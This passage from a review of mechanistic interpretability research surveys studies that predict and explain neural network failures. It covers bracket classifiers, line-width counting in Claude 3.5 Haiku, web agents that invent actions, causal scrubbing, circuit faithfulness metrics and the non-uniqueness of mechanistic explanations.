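A comparison with other predictors is therefore more informative. The table gives the probability that a method ranks a network from the nesting group above one outside it, so 0.5 is chance. None of the networks tested were used to fit the predictors.

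| Information used | Familiar training settings | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track negative depth | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When results were already available from networks trained with the same settings, the settings alone predicted best. For a new combination of depth and weight decay, the settings were almost useless, but the internal patterns still helped. General statistics, such as the largest attention weight and the average position that receives attention, predicted at least as well as the heads that people could interpret. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a network's internals contain useful information than that understanding the heads improves the prediction.

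The heads that predict the nesting rule also don't always help the network follow it. Li and colleagues replaced all of a network's attention with equal attention to every earlier position. Networks with heads that consistently attended to negative depths then followed the nesting rule less. Networks with heads that switched between negative and other depths, depending on how the string ended, followed it more, so the switching heads had worked against the rule even though their presence predicted it. The researchers suggest that these heads either are a side effect of learning the rule or malfunction on the test strings.

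The same intervention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by 0.6 percent on average, and its effects on ordinary strings were only weakly related to its effects on test strings. An ablation on familiar inputs can therefore miss a component that matters a great deal on unfamiliar ones.

The researchers found a similar predictive pattern in 79 larger transformers that turned English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a network that moves the main verb's auxiliary produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while one that moves the first auxiliary starts with "Doesn't". Attention heads that attended to the main auxiliary on ordinary sentences predicted which auxiliary a network would move with a score of 0.76, but ablating those heads had almost no effect on the choice.

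In both tasks, the researchers knew the candidate rules in advance and had many networks to compare. Neither is usually true when someone wants to predict how a single deployed model will fail.

### Counting the characters in a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a deployed model, continues text whose lines have a maximum width. In their main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Counting the preceding space, "tin" would bring the line to 46 and fit, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. The model receives only tokens, with no indication of how many characters each contains.

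Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the character count together. Each multiplies the number of tokens since the last line break by a typical token length of about four characters, and corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter. The combined estimate, as read by probes after the early layers, is typically off by about five characters.

The model represents the 150 possible counts along a winding curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of the variation in their average positions. On a straight line, neighbouring counts would be hard to distinguish unless the line were very long, and giving every count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues changed the model's prediction about the line break by replacing the count in the six dimensions with another one.

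A similar curve represents the width of earlier lines. An attention head detects whether the current line is nearly full by rotating one curve relative to the other. For example, a count of 42 might line up with a width of 47, and the head would then attend most strongly to the previous line break when five characters remain. A single head can't always distinguish different distances, and one head gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Several heads with different offsets can together tell such distances apart.

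Finally, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the likely next word. It stores the two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports similar position features in open models.

To find inputs that would disrupt the count, Gurnee and colleagues looked at what the counting heads did in other kinds of text. In records of changes to computer code, the characters "@@" mark a place from which a line's length should sometimes be counted, and the heads attended to these characters as well as to line breaks. The researchers inferred that "@@" might also draw the heads' attention away from line breaks in ordinary prose, where it has no such meaning.

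The researchers inserted the characters into the example without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to the characters, and the model no longer reliably predicted a line break, to which it had originally assigned a probability of 79 percent. The characters also changed the model's answers when the researchers asked it directly which of two pieces of text was shorter.

For comparison, the researchers inserted 180 different pairs of characters at the same places. Most pairs made a line break only moderately less likely, and it usually remained the top prediction. The few pairs that caused a large drop came mostly from code, and pairs that diverted more of the heads' attention tended to have larger effects. It is therefore unlikely that just any odd insertion would have worked. However, the detailed test used one passage, and the researchers found "@@" by observing the heads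 on other text, not by deriving it from the shape of the curves.

### Predicting whether an answer is right

A mechanism can also help predict which individual answers are wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They assumed that the model is more likely to answer correctly if it computes the same intermediate quantities as it does on familiar inputs.

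In the task with two names, the key quantity is whether the answer is the first or the second name. The researchers found the directions in the residual stream that carry this quantity by searching for ones whose values they could copy between prompts to change the answer as expected. To judge the model's answer to a new prompt, they copied the value from that run into runs on several ordinary prompts that the model gets right. If the new answer is the first name, and copying makes the model give the first name in nine of ten ordinary prompts, the score is 0.9 and the new answer is probably right. A low score means the model probably did not compute the quantity properly.

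They compared this method with the model's own confidence and with a probe that they had trained on right and wrong answers. The price task asks whether an item costs between two given amounts. Each number is the probability that a method scores a right answer above a wrong one:

| Method | Names, ordinary | Names from another language | Prices, ordinary | New currency format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
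| Confidence in the first tokens | 0.935 | 0.767 | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.822 | 0.607 | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Copying the key quantities | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probe was the best of the three on ordinary prices, but close to guessing when the currency format changed. Across five tasks with two such changes each, copying the key quantities gave the best predictions for eight of the ten changes. This method's advantage depended on how much researchers knew about the mechanism. It did slightly worse than the model's confidence on ordinary multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects, which share little except their format.

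A quantity can strongly affect a model's answer but be a poor predictor of whether the answer is right. Huang and colleagues found such quantities in early layers, probably because the model computes them correctly even when it makes a mistake later. By contrast, the switching heads in the bracket classifiers predicted behaviour without contributing to it.

This method can flag a particular answer as possibly wrong, but only after the model has run on the input. It doesn't identify a new class of difficult inputs in advance, as analysis of the bracket circuit did, or predict what the wrong answer will be.

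### Web agents that invent buttons

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, as it worked on live websites, where each decision depends on the page, the task and the model's earlier actions. At every step the model received a list of possible actions, but 32.6 percent of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a used car, it tried to type into an unlisted search box, although it could have clicked on "Shop".

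A probe at the end of the prompt predicted these errors before the model had written anything, with a score of 0.80 on the same scale as before. The researchers then changed the activations along a direction found by another probe, at the point where the model starts to specify the page element. This corrected 85 percent of the invented actions but turned 7 percent of valid actions into invented ones. When the researchers changed the text format of the list of actions, the probes became much less accurate and the correction much less effective, so the direction depended on the format as well as on the error.

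These predictions came from probes trained on labelled errors, without a known mechanism. The researchers looked for a mechanism by strengthening and weakening attention heads and MLP layers, but the best combination corrected only 8.9 percent of the invented actions. In this more realistic setting, they could predict and prevent many errors but could not explain how the model made them.

Patching showed that the list of actions influenced the model's choice, but not which property of the list led to an error. In about half of the valid steps, the model had used the same page element before, so it could recover the element from its history when the researchers corrupted the list. The researchers also tried to build matched pairs of right and wrong decisions by removing the action the model had chosen. The model then invented an action in only 38 percent of cases, and after a single step the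 two runs had diverged too far to compare.

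## Whether the disorder lies in the networks or in the methods

Aghzal and colleagues found no mechanism behind their web agent's invented actions. Either the model has no simple mechanism for them, or the researchers studied parts that do not correspond to it. Similarly, when researchers describe a network as a disorganized collection of rules, they may have divided it into the wrong parts. They may also make the opposite error and conclude that a network runs a clean algorithm because they tested it on too few kinds of input.

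### A plausible account of a bracket checker

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a way to find out whether an account of a network is too clean. Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, applied it to a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 round brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The network is right on 99.99 percent of random strings. The researchers had already examined it by hand and proposed this account:

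1. A head in the first layer computes, at each position, the share of "(" among the brackets from there to the end.
2. MLP layers turn these shares into two tests. A string passes the count test if exactly half of its brackets are "(". It passes the nesting test if "(" never makes up more than half of the brackets from any position to the end.
3. Two later heads use the result of the count test and another uses the result of the nesting test. The network answers "balanced" if the string passes both.

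If this is right, the two counting heads affect the answer only through whether the string passes the count test. Replacing a counting head's output on "(())" with its output on any other string that passes should therefore make no difference. Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements that the account allows at once, and feeds random strings to every component that the account treats as irrelevant. The score is

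loss recovered = 1 − (loss after replacements − original loss) / loss with shuffled answers

The account recovered 88 percent of the loss but left out a step. The counting heads also check whether the string starts with "(", and adding this check raised the score to 93 percent. The researchers point out that the 88 percent alone would not have revealed the omission, since the test usually gives the same result with or without the check.

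When they also specified how the earlier layers compute both tests, the score fell to 72 percent. Even that score overstates how well the account explains the network, because shuffling the answers of such a confident network produces a very large loss. After the replacements, the network's loss was 1.22, higher than the 0.57 a program would get by giving every string a 26 percent chance of being balanced, which is about the true share. The network's accuracy was still 82 percent, compared with 74 percent for always answering "unbalanced", so the account captures part of the mechanism.

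Some of the drop is due to how strict the method is. The nesting head responds to a failure at any position, and the researchers replaced its input separately at up to 40 positions, so one poor replacement could change the answer. The test was also lenient in one way, because it used only random strings and left out the deliberately tricky ones in the training data.

### Simplified models that match only on familiar inputs

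Researchers often simplify a network's activations before interpreting them, for example by keeping only the few directions along which the activations vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplified network still behaves like the original. They trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets of 20 types, up to ten levels deep. An attention head in the second layer finds the last unmatched bracket by comparing a vector at the current position with vectors at earlier positions.

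The researchers could reduce these vectors to four dimensions and get the same prediction nearly every time on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original networks were still almost perfect, but the simplified ones often disagreed with them. Someone who studied only the simplified networks would conclude that the originals were more brittle than they are. The four dimensions seem to preserve coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and to lose finer distinctions that the networks need for new arrangements.

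Another simplification made the network look better than it is. When the researchers forced the head to attend only to its top-scoring position, the simplified version's predictions matched the original's except on strings nested more deeply than those in training. On those strings, the original got about 75 percent of closing brackets right, and the simplified version did slightly better.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer transformers trained on Java code. Simplified versions of attention heads matched the originals less well on other programming languages, especially when the network had to repeat an earlier word. For one head, agreement on repeated words was 75 percent in Java and as low as 61 percent in other languages. Deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference, so whether a simplification is reliable can depend on the kind of new input.

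One possible reason is that a feature's importance does not determine how much of the variation in activations it explains. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network in which keeping two directions was enough to preserve an easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on a harder feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four.

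### Who gets the ball?

The names task, in which GPT-2 small completes "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to", has the most studied circuit in a language model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this circuit and proposed that it carries out a short procedure:

1. Find all the names: Anna, Tom, Tom.
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once.
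3. Output the name that is left.

At the second "Tom", some of the circuit's attention heads detect that the name has occurred before. Other heads carry this information to the end of the text, where it makes a group called name movers attend less to Tom. The name movers attend to Anna instead and copy that name to the output. When the rest of the model was ablated, the circuit kept 87 percent of the full model's average logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one.

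The procedure should fail on a slightly longer text: "Anna and Tom went to the park. Anna was happy. Tom gave a ball to". Both names now occur twice, so step 2 discards both. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time on texts of this kind, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence repeated Tom instead, the figure was 0.4 percent. The account predicted a real weakness, though the researchers acknowledge that someone could have found it without the circuit.

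However, a model that relied only on this procedure would have no basis for choosing between the names, and GPT-2 small still usually chose correctly. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the model with the circuit on longer texts:

| Text | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Faithfulness |
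|---|---|---|---|
| Anna once, Tom twice | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Anna twice, Tom twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Anna three times, Tom twice | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did better than the model on the texts where the procedure should fail. Nainani and colleagues attributed this to how researchers isolate the circuit. In the original texts only Tom occurs twice, so the circuit includes a connection from the second "Tom" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from the other words. The test replaces all connections outside the circuit with averages. In the longer texts, the repeated "Anna" therefore can't affect those heads, and the circuit always discards Tom. In the full model, one of the heads involved divides its attention between the two repeated names.

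The researchers then searched for new circuits on the longer texts and found all the original heads, with 92 and 85 percent overlap in the connections, plus new connections from the added words. The procedure is therefore too simple a description of these heads, which handle a wider range of texts than it suggests.

### Dividing a network into different parts

An orderly computation can also look like a heap of rules. Neurons are the obvious parts to study, but under the superposition hypothesis, concepts have to share them. Suppose two neurons have to store three concepts. The network can give each concept its own direction, spaced evenly around a circle:

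A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later neuron can read a concept by using that concept's direction as its input weights and replacing a negative total with zero. If only A is present, the readings for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. But the first neuron's activation changes with all three concepts and the second's with B and C, so a list of what each neuron responds to would look jumbled.

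Superposition can also cause real errors. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and each concept reads only 0.5. Superposition works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together. Describing the network by directions removes the apparent disorder but doesn't correct these errors.

To find such directions, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts activations into a longer list of features and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the quantity that its training minimizes:

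squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature activations

A larger λ pushes the autoencoder to use fewer features at a time. For the two neurons above, a good autoencoder would find three features. But Cirillo and colleagues warn that the features an autoencoder finds may not include the concept a researcher is looking for. Barez and colleagues list instability among the method's problems, because different random starts can produce different features.

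Researchers can also divide up the weights, because a weight matrix is a sum of simpler matrices that each read from one direction and write to another. The transformer that adds modulo 113 has 512 neurons, but ten directions describe almost all of the map from neurons to logits. Similarly, the two accounts of addition in language models, one in terms of neurons with rules and the other in terms of a helix, may describe the same calculation.

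Whether a part seems to matter can depend on how we choose the parts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a system with four inputs, each 0 or 1. Let P be whether the first two inputs match and Q whether the last two match. The output, R, is 1 if P and Q are equal. We can describe the system's internal state by P and Q, or equally well by P and R, because P and R determine Q. Changing P changes the output if we hold Q fixed, as in the first description, but not if we hold R fixed, as in the second.

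### Components that take over after an ablation

When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers in GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads, which they call backup name movers, took over their function. They suggest that this backup behavior comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

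Backup heads make the evidence for bags of heuristics harder to interpret. If ablating a rule barely changes the answer, many small rules may support that answer, or one main mechanism may have a backup. Researchers can distinguish these cases by measuring what the remaining components contribute before and after the ablation, because ordinary rules contribute all along and a backup's contribution rises only once the main component is gone.

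To check whether their circuit lacked such parts, Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads, K, from the circuit and from the full model. They then compared the two average logit differences:

incompleteness = |circuit without K − model without K|

For a circuit that contains everything relevant, the result should be close to zero for every set of heads K. It was small when K was chosen at random or was one whole group of heads, but a search for the worst K raised it to 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. The sets found by this search mixed heads from several groups and had no clear interpretation. The circuit therefore lacked parts that the model can use, despite its high faithfulness score.

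### Scores that depend on the ablation

Wang, Nainani and Zhang and their colleagues gave this circuit faithfulness scores between 87 and 95.6 percent, but other reasonable tests give far more varied results. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) ablated whole heads or single connections, replaced activations with averages or with activations from another prompt, and did so at every position or only where the circuit required it. Some scores were below 0 percent, which means the circuit preferred the wrong name, and others were above 100 percent. The version of the test that best matched the original hypothesis had a median score well above 100 percent.

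A circuit's score even depends on whether its results are averaged across prompts before or after they are divided by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so averaging first gives the circuit a score of 100 percent, although it matches the model on neither prompt. Dividing first gives scores of 75 and 200 percent, which average 137.5 percent. For the real circuit, the middle half of the per-prompt scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

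Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation helps to define the task, and they do not conclude that the scores are meaningless. The circuit only has to choose the name when the ablated activations are replaced with averages from similar sentences, but it also has to work out that a name is needed when they are set to zero.

They demonstrated this on a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew because they had compiled its weights from a program. The transformer computes the share of x's in the text so far. One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every text. Replacing this connection's activation with one from another text therefore changes nothing, but setting it to zero breaks the calculation, so whether the connection belongs to the correct circuit depends on the type of ablation. When the researchers used the same ablation to define the correct circuit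 and to search for it, all three automatic search methods they tried recovered it perfectly.

### Many explanations that fit equally well

Even with a fixed test, several explanations can pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that gave the right answers without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to describe each neuron as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent descriptions, or about 45,500 in total.

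They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that responded to interventions as its steps would. Different algorithms, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a", can compute the same function. They tried two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each.

Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of gate descriptions rising from 38 to 910,000 as the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. Training one network on several functions reduced the number, up to about four functions. These are toy examples, and a task with only four distinct inputs, apart from some added noise, provides few ways to rule out a wrong explanation. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s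 from 1s.

Méloux and colleagues consider several responses to the problem that more than one explanation can fit the same network. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the options to one. Stricter criteria might help, such as requiring a reason for every component that an explanation omits. Researchers could also accept several explanations that predict equally well, as physicists do with two formulations of classical mechanics.

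This experiment leaves open which complete procedure the network uses. All 45,500 descriptions give the right output for every input, so choosing the wrong one would not make a complete procedure look partial. Researchers can show that a procedure is partial from the network's wrong answers alone, but they need a reliable account of the network's internals to claim that the procedure is a heap of rules.

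Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise a more general problem. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers match each of the algorithm's variables to part of the network's activations, patch that part, and count how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They usually match variables only to neurons or linear directions. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, Sutter and colleagues proved that if researchers can use any reversible mapping between activations and variables, every algorithm for a task perfectly fits every network that solves it.

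The proof assumes that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that each layer can lead to any output. A flexible enough mapping can then perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network, by identifying the input from the activations, calculating what the algorithm would do, and selecting activations that lead to that output.

The problem also arises in practice. For the sentences with two names, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm whose only internal variable is the order of the names. A non-linear mapping matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. A linear mapping came close to a perfect match only when the models were fully trained.

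Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem proves only that a mapping exists, not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. But they scored the learned mappings on held-out examples, so testing on more examples of the same kind is not enough. Geiger and colleagues, who defend this kind of matching, agree that looser mappings may allow too many claims about what a network represents. They argue for approaching the question through generalization and prediction.

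According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), even perfect agreement under interventions does not determine where the network represents a variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats mappings as non-unique and compares networks by whether their interpretations are equivalent.

Most of the interventions on arithmetic and game-playing networks used neurons, attention heads or linear directions, so the theorem does not directly count against them. The first Othello interventions used non-linear probes, but linear probes later worked equally well.

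### Full explanations or useful fragments

If many explanations fit, researchers have to decide how much an explanation should cover. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) describe the field's main goal as comprehensive explanations that people can understand, built up from neurons and circuits, and judge that most current research addresses only fragments of it. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is even stricter and requires an explanation to leave almost nothing about a network's accuracy to coincidence.

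Other researchers think partial explanations can be enough. Geiger and colleagues (2025) defend explanations that ignore low-level detail, as long as the simplified account responds to interventions in the same way as the network. Méloux and colleagues (2025) describe a pragmatic view that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict or control a model. Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey treats "pragmatic" and "ambitious" interpretability as separate research orientations. They doubt that current mechanistic methods are enough to address the most important failures, and they list false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks.

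For partial algorithms, how much researchers need to explain depends on what they claim. Explaining part of a network can be enough to show that it has a particular fault. Gao and colleagues, for instance, explained why their bracket counter fails on long lists, but they did not explain the rest of the network. To claim that a network has no other faults, researchers would need to test every input or account for everything that can affect the answer.

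### Checks on a claim of a partial algorithm

Each test can miss one of the two errors, so a claim that a network runs a particular partial algorithm is most credible when it passes several:

1. The full network gives wrong answers to valid inputs. Errors that appear only in a simplified or ablated version don't count.
2. The proposed mechanism reproduces individual wrong answers as well as right ones, including on kinds of input that the researchers did not use to find it.
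3. Interventions target the step that is supposedly missing or imprecise. If a network ignores carries, patching in a different carry should leave the next digit unchanged. If it computes them imprecisely, the digit should change, but sometimes to a wrong value.
4. The rules still look separate when researchers describe the network by directions, features or weights instead of neurons, and no short description generates them all.
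5. The researchers ablate related components together and check whether others start to compensate.
6. The result holds under more than one kind of ablation and on most individual inputs, and the same analysis fails on a network with random weights.
7. The mechanism predicts new failures, and preferably the wrong answers themselves, better than a guess based only on how long or unusual the input is.
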